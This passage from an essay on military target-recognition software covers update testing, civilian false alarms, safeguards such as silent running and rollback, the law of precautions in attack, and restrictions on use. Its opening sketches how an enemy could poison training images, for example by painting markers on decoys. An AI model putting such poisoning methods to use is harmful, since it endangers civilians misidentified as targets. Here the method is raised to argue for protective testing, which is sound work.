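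An enemy can also plant misleading data. CSIS found that some Ukrainian companies collect training images from social media, where anyone can post a staged video. Without access to the labels, the enemy could paint a white square on wrecks and dummy launchers, wait for labelers to mark hundreds of them as harmless, and then paint the square on working launchers. It could also fit its military pickups with a roof rack popular among local farmers, hoping that the retrained model will mistake farmers' trucks for military ones and that the resulting strikes will discredit the force using it.

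No attack of this kind on Ukraine's data appears to have become public. The protections Ukraine has described, such as the ban on downloads, mostly prevent leaks and do little to keep out bad images. The ministry screens companies for ties to Russia, which makes sabotage by an insider less likely. But the ban on handling footage also keeps developers from looking through the images, so they have little chance of noticing that a batch is mislabeled or contains no buses.

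### An update that raises accuracy and endangers civilians

A unit tests an update on 1,000 images, 900 of military vehicles and 100 of civilian ones. The last two rows of the table apply the same error rates to a road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military.

| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Military images labeled correctly, of 900 | 720 | 828 |
| Civilian images flagged as targets, of 100 | 2 | 8 |
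| Overall accuracy on the test | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| Overall accuracy on the road | 97.8% | 92.0% |
| Civilian vehicles flagged on the road, of 990 | 20 | 79 |

The update raises accuracy on the test by ten points but quadruples errors against civilians. Accuracy rises despite these errors because nine in ten test images are military. On the road, the update lowers accuracy by almost six points, because it finds about one more military vehicle but wrongly flags 59 more civilian ones.

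The test is too small to firmly rule out chance as the cause of the rise from two errors to eight, so a developer in a hurry could dismiss it. If the updated model repeats both of the old mistakes and adds six, two equally good models would produce a result this lopsided about 3 percent of the time. If none of the mistakes overlap, they would do so about 11 percent of the time. If the test had 1,000 civilian images and errors rose from 20 to 80, chance would not be a reasonable explanation. The unit needs more civilian images before it can rely on the comparison, and it should treat the rise as real until then.

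The developers should also compare the two models at the same false-alarm rate by raising the updated model's threshold until it flags only two of the 100 civilian images. If it still labels 760 military vehicles correctly, it is better than the old model without putting civilians at greater risk. If it labels only 700 correctly, most of the apparent progress came from flagging everything more readily.

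### Safeguards and the time they cost

Several safeguards can catch a bad update or limit the harm it does. The times below are rough estimates for a hypothetical force that already has a shared video system like DELTA.

| Safeguard | Preparation | Delay for each update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set with civilian objects | Weeks | Under an hour |
| Silent running beside the old model | A day or two | One to three days |
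| Staged release | Hours | Two days to a week |
| Rollback to the old version | Hours | None, unless needed |
| Limits on change approved in advance | Weeks or months | None within the limits |

A fixed test set lets testers compare every version on the same images. It should contain hundreds of examples of each important civilian object, in every season the model may face, so that testers can detect forgetting as well as new false alarms. Developers should not see it. In Ukraine, companies send their code to the ministry, which could run every new model on a hidden set of civilian images before releasing it. The set becomes outdated as the enemy and the traffic change, so testers need to add recent local images and report the scores on those separately.

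In silent running, the new model processes live video, but its labels go only to a log, and operators continue to see the old model's boxes. If the two versions disagree on 80 vehicles a day and a checker needs five minutes for each, one person can review a day's disagreements in under seven hours. The small chips on cheap drones may not be able to run two models, but a server that receives the drones' video can. The method doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the checker should also look at a few vehicles on which they agree.

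In a staged release, a few units receive the update first. If 100 units each see 50 civilian vehicles a day, and the update raises the false-alarm rate by six percentage points, releasing it everywhere produces 300 extra false alarms a day, compared with 15 if only five units receive it. The force should choose units whose analysts have time to check every alarm. It should also ask those analysts to report unfamiliar kinds of mistake, because operators learn over months which errors to expect from their software, and an update can immediately make that knowledge out of date.

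A rollback returns units to the previous version of the model. It takes minutes on a server if someone has kept the old model with its threshold and its filter for unfamiliar objects. A drone at the front may have to wait days for a technician. The enemy may also have learned to evade the old version, in which case a rollback protects civilians from the update's new errors but brings back the old version's missed targets.

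To trace a mistaken strike to an update, investigators need to know which version of the model was running. A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since September 8, 2026, partly addresses this need. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that organizations must verify performance benchmarks before they deploy an AI capability and monitor them during use. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Each organization decides which risks its benchmarks cover, so the instruction, as reported, does not guarantee a test on civilian vehicles.

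Approving limits in advance removes much of the delay. American law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan that describes future changes to its software, their risks, and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A military plan might allow developers to add winter images of existing classes on the same day, as long as false alarms on every civilian class stay below a fixed limit. Adding "pickup" as a military class, or lowering the threshold, would require a new review.

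The comparison with medicine has weaknesses. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease, and tumors do not change their appearance in response to a scanner. The Food and Drug Administration is also independent of the manufacturers, while an armed force would approve its own plan. Even so, limits set in a quiet month should be better than limits set during an offensive.

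### Reports of civilian harm as a source of truth

All these safeguards depend on knowing what the software got wrong. Even if a test set shows that a model mistakes tractors for launchers, it can't show whether the vehicle destroyed in a particular drone strike was a tractor. The drone's video usually ends at the explosion. The people who know who was in the vehicle are relatives, neighbors, doctors and local journalists.

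The 2021 drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, shows how long a strike record can stay wrong. American forces followed a white Toyota for hours and destroyed it because they believed it carried explosives. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks. It admitted killing ten civilians after New York Times reporters found that the driver worked for an aid organization. Anyone building a training set from strike records during those weeks would have labeled the car a confirmed target.

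One verified report can correct many labels. Investigators match its time and place to the strike log, retrieve the image and the model version, and correct the label. They can then use the network's embeddings to search the archive for similar vehicles with the same wrong label. The corrected images also belong in the fixed test set, so that testing shows whether a later version repeats the mistake.

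Such reports are an incomplete sample. Few come from enemy-held territory or places without a phone signal, and some are propaganda. A lack of reports therefore doesn't show that an update is safe, especially when hardly anyone is employed to receive and check them.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. The same cuts left one person on Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team. If a basic assessment takes two working days, one person can complete about 125 a year, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a permanent program and pushed all the services to adopt it by September. The Pentagon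 was expanding its use of targeting software just after removing most of the people who could tell developers when a strike had killed civilians.

### The dispute over speed

Fedorov has said that Ukraine "must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". Those who agree with him can point out that keeping the old model can also get people killed. If it misses launchers under a new kind of net, those launchers may fire on a town. Soldiers who rely on it may walk into an ambush that a newer version would have detected. It can also lead to strikes on civilians if traffic has changed since it was last trained. A week of testing may therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents, and no test set will ever fully match the battlefield.

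Haye Kesteloo of DroneXL adds that Ukraine is fighting for its survival and can't wait for an international consensus on autonomous weapons. Supporters of AI targeting also argue that a drone that recognizes a military vehicle before striking is less dangerous to bystanders than artillery fired at map coordinates. That argument holds only if the recognition works, which is uncertain after an untested update.

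The opposing argument is that an untested update endangers people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Its error rate is unknown until the force uses it near them. Soldiers may accept new equipment with known faults because it protects them, but a farmer in a pickup gets little of that protection and may be the first person affected by a fault.

In Ukraine, a person makes the final decision. The defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets, UNITED24 Media reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes weapons that kill without a person first making a genuine judgment. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a human check is largely an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. He also said a country facing an existential threat will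 use whatever means it has. If he is right about the pressure, human approval is a weak defense against a bad update, particularly in the first days, when operators don't yet know its typical mistakes.

Lt. Gen. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, has said a commander will ultimately be held responsible for a strike, not a machine or a software engineer. Holding the commander responsible is fair only if the commander has learned what the model's most recent update changed.

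A quick update is easiest to justify when the old model's main fault is missing enemy targets and few civilians are nearby. On the 1,000 test images, the example's update finds 108 more military vehicles but also flags six more civilian ones, a trade that a commander on an evacuated front might defend. The same update is indefensible on the civilian road, where it adds 59 false alarms for one more target. If the old model's main fault is flagging civilians, a hurried update is a poor remedy, because the force can immediately raise the threshold or switch off the faulty label while it tests a replacement.

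Preparation also resolves much of the dispute, because running a fixed test set takes less than an hour and skipping it saves almost no time. The remaining dispute is over the days needed for silent running and staged release. During those days, the new version can mark objects for analysts who check every label, while weapons continue to use the old one. Ukraine may sometimes have good reason to shorten even that delay, but a British company adapting the same data for a war that has not begun does not.

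## Deciding whether to use, restrict or withhold the system

An invaded country can't wait as long for test results as a company preparing for a future war, but both have to decide what they owe to people whom an untested system might mistake for targets.

### What soldiers owe civilians before they move a system

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer describes Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could leave, although armed Germans could have come out shooting. Walzer considers this ordinary good soldiering, not heroism. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) explains Walzer's view that soldiers must actively try to avoid harming civilians, and accept some extra danger to do so, rather than merely not intend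 the harm.

Testing a recognizer on local tractors is a similar precaution. The force has to assign analysts, fly over defended ground, and perhaps fight for weeks without the software. If it skips the test to avoid this, local farmers bear the risk that the software will mistake their tractors for military vehicles.

A force that would test its software before using it near its own villages owes foreign villages the same test, because the risks it should accept to protect civilians don't depend on their nationality. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin took a different view in 2005, arguing that a state must put its soldiers at risk for its own civilians and for those under its control, but not for the enemy's. Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied that Israeli soldiers retaking a kibbutz captured by Hezbollah should accept the same risks whether the civilians inside were Israelis, American supporters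 of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers brought in as human shields. Luban agrees, and adds that nothing in the laws of war ranks civilians by nationality.

According to McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, the traditional view is that this duty requires combatants to accept greater risk only up to a threshold, and theorists disagree about where it lies. Luban rejects two arguments for lowering the threshold. The first gives soldiers extra value because they are military assets, which counts their value twice. The second is that the public won't tolerate casualties, but this would mean that a country owes less care the less it wants to fight.

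### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I makes precautions in attack a legal duty. Queguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, treats it as the primary source for what an attacker must do. A presentation from IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, divides the article into seven duties, including taking constant care to spare civilians, doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and taking feasible precautions in choosing weapons. Customary law binds even states outside the protocol, such as the United States, and Diakonia's *IHL Principle of Precautions in Attack* notes that the Red Cross study of that law contains the same central duty.

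The article doesn't mention software testing. Most of its duties apply to attacks, and a force may move a recognizer to a new theater months before it plans an attack. A commander can also verify a target without relying on the software, for example by having someone watch the vehicle for an hour. The case for a legal duty to revalidate is therefore strongest when a strike depends on the software's label, because a "launcher" label does little to verify a target if nobody knows how often it is wrong in snow.

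Much depends on the word "feasible", which Luban notes the protocol does not define. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the word to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A test that was practicable in a quiet October may not be in December, when the enemy is attacking. This excuses the commander in December more than the superiors who had the autumn to prepare. Those superiors have duties under Articles 86 and 87, which cover failures to act and the duties of commanders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists both articles among the rules that apply to military AI.

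### Failures that are certain but unpredictable

Some failures can be likely across a group of systems even when nobody can predict a particular one. A developer might say that nobody could have known the software would mistake this particular trailer for a launcher. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* is partly about this defense, and UNIDIR (2021) described the failures of autonomous systems as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate" when announcing it. If each system moved to a new theater independently has a one-in-five chance of a serious hidden fault, a force that moves ten has an 89 percent chance of at least one, even though it can't name the system or the fault.

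*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) describes a paradox about blame. If testing and review gave a military no specific reason to expect a problem with the data, nobody could reasonably blame it for being unprepared. Yet all autonomous systems fail, and that may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. Holland Michel asked in *Popular Science* how anyone could "enshrine" accountability for faults that existing tests could not have found.

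One reply is that the argument applies to every weapon, since rifles jam and missiles go astray. An essay on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that at least one person is usually responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. Responsibility for some accidents is less clear, the essay concedes, but it argues that this is no reason to prefer guns and missiles. A more practical reply is that testers can't tell from a general warning what to look for. According to Defense One (2015), they can harden a system only against known risks.

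Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, conclude that soldiers who use autonomous weapons outside the conditions set for them are to blame for the resulting deaths. They draw an analogy with bridges, which engineers build to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or law requires. Nobody is to blame if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, but a driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons is to blame if it collapses.

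If a target recognizer trained in the desert is used in snow without testing, the risk of wrongful targeting is largely foreseeable. Nobody can predict which trailer the system will mistake for a launcher, but anyone can see from the training record that the data contains no snow. The general weakness is also well publicized. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons to share self-driving cars' hidden failure modes and poor handling of uncertainty. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) uses the example of a targeting model trained on forest data that misidentifies vehicles in the desert, a kind of failure that poor validation leaves undetected.

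Testing on a local sample can reveal an error that nobody predicted. If the software mistakes one tractor in 100 for a launcher, a test on 300 independent tractors has a 95 percent chance of revealing the error. If it mistakes one in 10,000, the chance is only 3 percent. A force that ran the test can fairly say it could not have known about the rarer error, but a force that skipped it can't say the same about the more common one.

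### Whether to wait for local tests

The strictest position is that a force should not use a system before validating it locally. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives a good argument for this, although it uses the argument to guide the use of such weapons, not to ban them. A weapon's reliability depends partly on the place, the conditions and the users. A rifle that works in a temperate forest may jam in a sandy desert, so a commander in the forest can't rely on a score from the desert. A firm rule is also harder to argue away under pressure than a judgment about acceptable risk.

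For a state under invasion, this rule could mean leaving a useful system switched off while enemy launchers fire on its towns. But that state is fighting on its own territory, so before the war it can film local vehicles, such as tractors in the snow, and ask the drivers to identify them. A state that chooses a distant war can't easily check who is driving behind enemy lines. It might have to fight the first weeks without the software, which is a reasonable burden because it chose the war and when to start it.

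The rule's main weakness is that it leaves out what the force will use instead. If the alternative is artillery fired at map coordinates, withholding the software may kill more civilians than using it.

A second position is to use the system if it is expected to do less harm than the realistic alternative. Spazian and colleagues note that there could even be a "moral obligation" to use a weapon that reduces overall harm. Part of the case concerns soldiers. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) draws on Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, by which he justifies drones in a just war because they keep soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller set a condition for civilians. Let r₁ be a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and r₂ the risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. Using them is permissible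 only if

r₂ < r₁.

They compare such weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are safer if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

An invented case shows what the second position implies about testing. An invaded state fires artillery at enemy launchers, and eight civilians die each week, some from its own shells and some from launchers it failed to destroy. With the software, three a week would die if it works in the snow and 15 if it doesn't. The state puts the chance of failure at one in three, so the expected number is

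⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 15 = 7.

A two-week test would show whether the software works. The state would then use the software if it works and artillery if it doesn't, and expected deaths under this policy would be about 4.7 a week.

| Plan for ten weeks | Expected deaths, weeks 1–2 | Expected deaths, weeks 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery only | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Software, never tested | 14 | 56 | 70 |
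| Artillery during the test, then the better method | 16 | 37 | 53 |
| Software during the test, then the better method | 14 | 37 | 51 |

Testing accounts for most of the lives saved. Starting the software early saves two more on average, but carries a one-in-three chance of 30 deaths in those two weeks instead of the 16 expected with artillery. In any campaign longer than about three weeks, waiting for the test saves more lives on average than using untested software throughout. The state's one-in-three estimate is a guess, and if the chance were one in two, the untested software would be worse than artillery from the start.

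The total also doesn't show who dies. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11, by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people and raising it fivefold for the other million. Lenman holds that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected, which counts against the second policy. Software that protects a town from launchers but mistakes tractors for them could shift risk to farmers in the same way. To know whether r₂ is below r₁ for farmers, the force needs the software's false-alarm rate on local tractors.

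Simpson and Müller's second condition is that r₂ must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. Local tests can lower this risk, so their defense of autonomous weapons supports testing wherever it is feasible. Their view is therefore closer to the strict rule than it first appears.

It is hard for a country choosing to fight a distant war to identify the realistic alternative to using the software. Almost any recognizer would look good compared with the country's least accurate bombs. Luban points out that an army can also withdraw, stay where it is or go around a building. A country that is not under attack can also postpone the operation, and it should include that option in the comparison.

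Under the third position, the care required depends on how urgent the need is and how much is at stake. An ambulance driver may go through a red light but still has to slow down and look. This fits the legal idea of feasible precautions and would let an invaded state start with a test on a few hundred labeled vehicles and restricted use, then keep testing as it fights. The same principle requires a full test from the distant power, because the stakes for civilians are as high and nothing forces it to hurry.

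Urgency is easy to claim, and the people who judge it usually want to use the system. American rules already allow a waiver of senior review for urgent military need. Some would also let an invaded state take more risk because its cause is just. In *Response*, a reply to Luban and others, Walzer asks whether acceptable risk depends on the justice of the war, and notes that Luban sets the question aside. A just cause may justify greater sacrifices by the state's own soldiers, but it is harder to see why it would reduce what they owe a farmer, who is equally innocent whichever side is right.

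Proportionate care is the most workable of the three positions, provided a force can't use urgency it created as a justification. A government that sets the date of an attack can't cite that date as a reason to skip the test. Urgency can justify a shorter test or starting with restricted use, but even an invaded state usually has time to film some of its own tractors for the test. The dispute over untested updates raises the same issue on a scale of days.

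### Newly arrived soldiers and newly moved software

Soldiers also misread places they don't know. A recruit from a city may mistake a shepherd's staff for a rifle, and fear and exhaustion make such mistakes more likely. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the common argument that autonomous weapons can't comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If people make many mistakes in an unfamiliar place, a flawed recognizer might still be an improvement.

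No published study appears to compare soldiers and software that are both new to a theater on the same images. Bloomberg's figures for soldiers and Maven are for recognizing tanks, and don't include how long the soldiers had known the theater. The 2021 Kabul strike shows that people can watch a car for hours and still misidentify it. This evidence doesn't establish whether soldiers or software would misidentify more civilians in the first month.

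The main argument for using people instead is that they can adapt after they arrive. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* presents a thought experiment in which an autonomous weapon fires at a house it mistakes for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the area would have realized that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper. A newcomer wouldn't have known this but could have asked. Soldiers can also admit doubt and learn within days that local hunters carry rifles. Their mistakes vary from person to person, whereas 200 drones running the same model may all mistake the same tractor for a launcher.

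Comparing the system with newly arrived troops favors testing it first, even if the troops are no more accurate. An arriving unit often works beside the one it replaces before taking over. Software can be introduced in a similar way, by testing it on a local sample and running it for a period without acting on its output. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* also argues that the right comparison is between people using the autonomous weapon and people using a traditional one, because both weapons depend on their users.

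### Who must tell whom

Spazian and colleagues write that responsibility for preventing unintended harm doesn't necessarily rest with one actor. Simpson and Müller divide it among three groups. Public authorities set the tolerance level, engineers build to it, and commanders must stay within the stated conditions. A driver who exceeds a bridge's weight limit is to blame only if someone has posted the limit, and commanders likewise need to know the limits of their software.

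The developer knows the training data best and must tell the tester where, in which months and with which sensors each set of images was taken. The record should also give the number of images of each civilian object, the share that is synthetic, and the objects the model most often confuses. If the record said only "trained on 150,000 military vehicles", the tester could not tell that the training data contained no buses. If the images are secret, the developer can still release the counts.

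The tester must compare that record with conditions in the place where the force wants to use the system. Spazian and colleagues say legal reviews of autonomous weapons would have to determine whether the training and testing environments closely match the proposed ones. The commander then needs a short statement of the operating envelope that gives the false-alarm rate for each type of civilian object and the number of each type tested. The statement should also list untested conditions, because a commander may otherwise assume the system is safe in them.

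The commander must keep the system within that envelope or refuse to use it, and must tell the people who approve strikes what the limits are. Information such as new disguises, mistaken strikes and changes in traffic also has to go back to the tester and developer. Simpson and Müller use the malaria drug mefloquine to explain why single cases aren't enough. Just as one patient's hallucinations can't show whether the drug causes too many, one mistaken strike can't show whether a weapon's error rate is too high, so someone has to collect the results from every unit. The commander also has to check information that the software doesn't supply, such as the outdated target record in the Minab strike.

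An exporting state has the hardest task, because the buyer may fight somewhere the seller has never tested the system. The state should ask where the buyer plans to use the system and refuse to describe it as validated for other places. The buyer also needs the training record, or at least its counts, and the means to run local tests. After the sale, the exporter should pass on faults that other customers discover. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess whether exported weapons could be used in serious violations of humanitarian law, but its list of covered arms doesn't include stand-alone recognition software. Sellers may fear that disclosing weaknesses will lose them the contract, so governments would probably have to require it as a condition of the export license.

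### Choices short of full use

A commander with incomplete evidence can restrict the system instead of simply approving or refusing it. Each restriction reduces the harm from some kinds of shift more than others.

| Restriction | Shift it mainly guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Label shift, and covariate shift if analysts can recognize the object | Civilians the software failed to mark |
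| Fewer target types | Concept shift, if it drops types that civilians also use | A snow-covered bus labeled "tank" |
| Areas without civilians | Label shift | Returning residents, allies, surrendering soldiers |
| A human check on each strike | Covariate shift, and concept shift if the checker has other information | Errors the checker can't see or has no time to examine |
| A time limit | Later shifts, especially enemy adaptation | Differences present on the first day |

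In an advisory role, the software marks objects for analysts but doesn't steer a weapon or put anything on a target list. If civilian traffic increases, the extra false alarms take up analysts' time, but nobody dies unless people repeat the software's mistake. Advisory use is a sensible first step in a new theater because it also produces labeled images. This safeguard becomes much weaker if commanders treat the marked objects as a list to work through.

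Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack can exclude the labels that put the most civilians at risk. In the earlier example of a road with ten military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, the software flagged nine military vehicles and 59 civilian ones. Suppose it labeled four of those military vehicles and nine of the civilian ones as tanks, and the rest as trucks or launchers. If the weapon may attack only objects labeled "tank", the number of civilian vehicles at risk falls from 59 to nine. The force gives up five real targets, and nine of the 13 remaining candidates are still civilian.

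Some would go further and let autonomous weapons attack only other machines, such as drones. Holland Michel told Popular Science that such a weapon could still attack people if its data about a building were incomplete. The restriction narrows the permitted targets, but the software still has to recognize them.

Areas without civilians offer the strongest protection against label shift, because there are no civilian vehicles to misidentify. Simpson and Müller suggest air combat, the deep sea, space and nearly uninhabited land. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a system clearing an enemy trench within a narrow area and time. Someone must confirm that the area is empty of civilians and keep checking, since residents return for their animals or belongings. Wounded or surrendering soldiers remain protected even in these areas, and friendly forces are still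 at risk, as the Tornado crew was in airspace with almost no civilians.

Simpson and Müller also propose weapons that patrol areas held by Islamic State and attack only pickups with heavy guns mounted on the back. This proposal is less convincing. The gun is a better clue than the pickup, but a drilling rig or a load of pipes might resemble it from above, and many civilians lived in those areas. They also expect fighters to learn new camouflage, and a fighter who covers the gun with a tarpaulin will look like a trader.

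When a person must approve each strike, the software chooses the candidate target and the person can stop the strike. This check works best if the person has a second sensor or a source on the ground. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* suggests that teams of people and machines alone would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. A force can strengthen the check by limiting strikes to the number its analysts can examine.

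A time limit works like the expiry date described earlier, but can be as short as a single mission. It does not protect against conditions that already differ from the training data when the system arrives, such as snow on the ground, so it should accompany a local test or another restriction.

Restrictions often work best in combination. An invaded state might let its software guide weapons only against tanks, on an evacuated front, with a person approving each strike and a review after two weeks. Elsewhere, the software would only give advice. A distant power could use the same restrictions after testing the system, but it has less reason to use them instead of testing.

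The force should withhold the system from weapons if it can't enforce the restrictions that the system needs. For example, if a drone will lose its radio link over a busy road, in a season missing from its training data, an operator can't check its targets and the force can't confine it to an empty area. The force can still run the software on video from drone flights without acting on its output, and label the results to gather evidence for reconsidering the decision.
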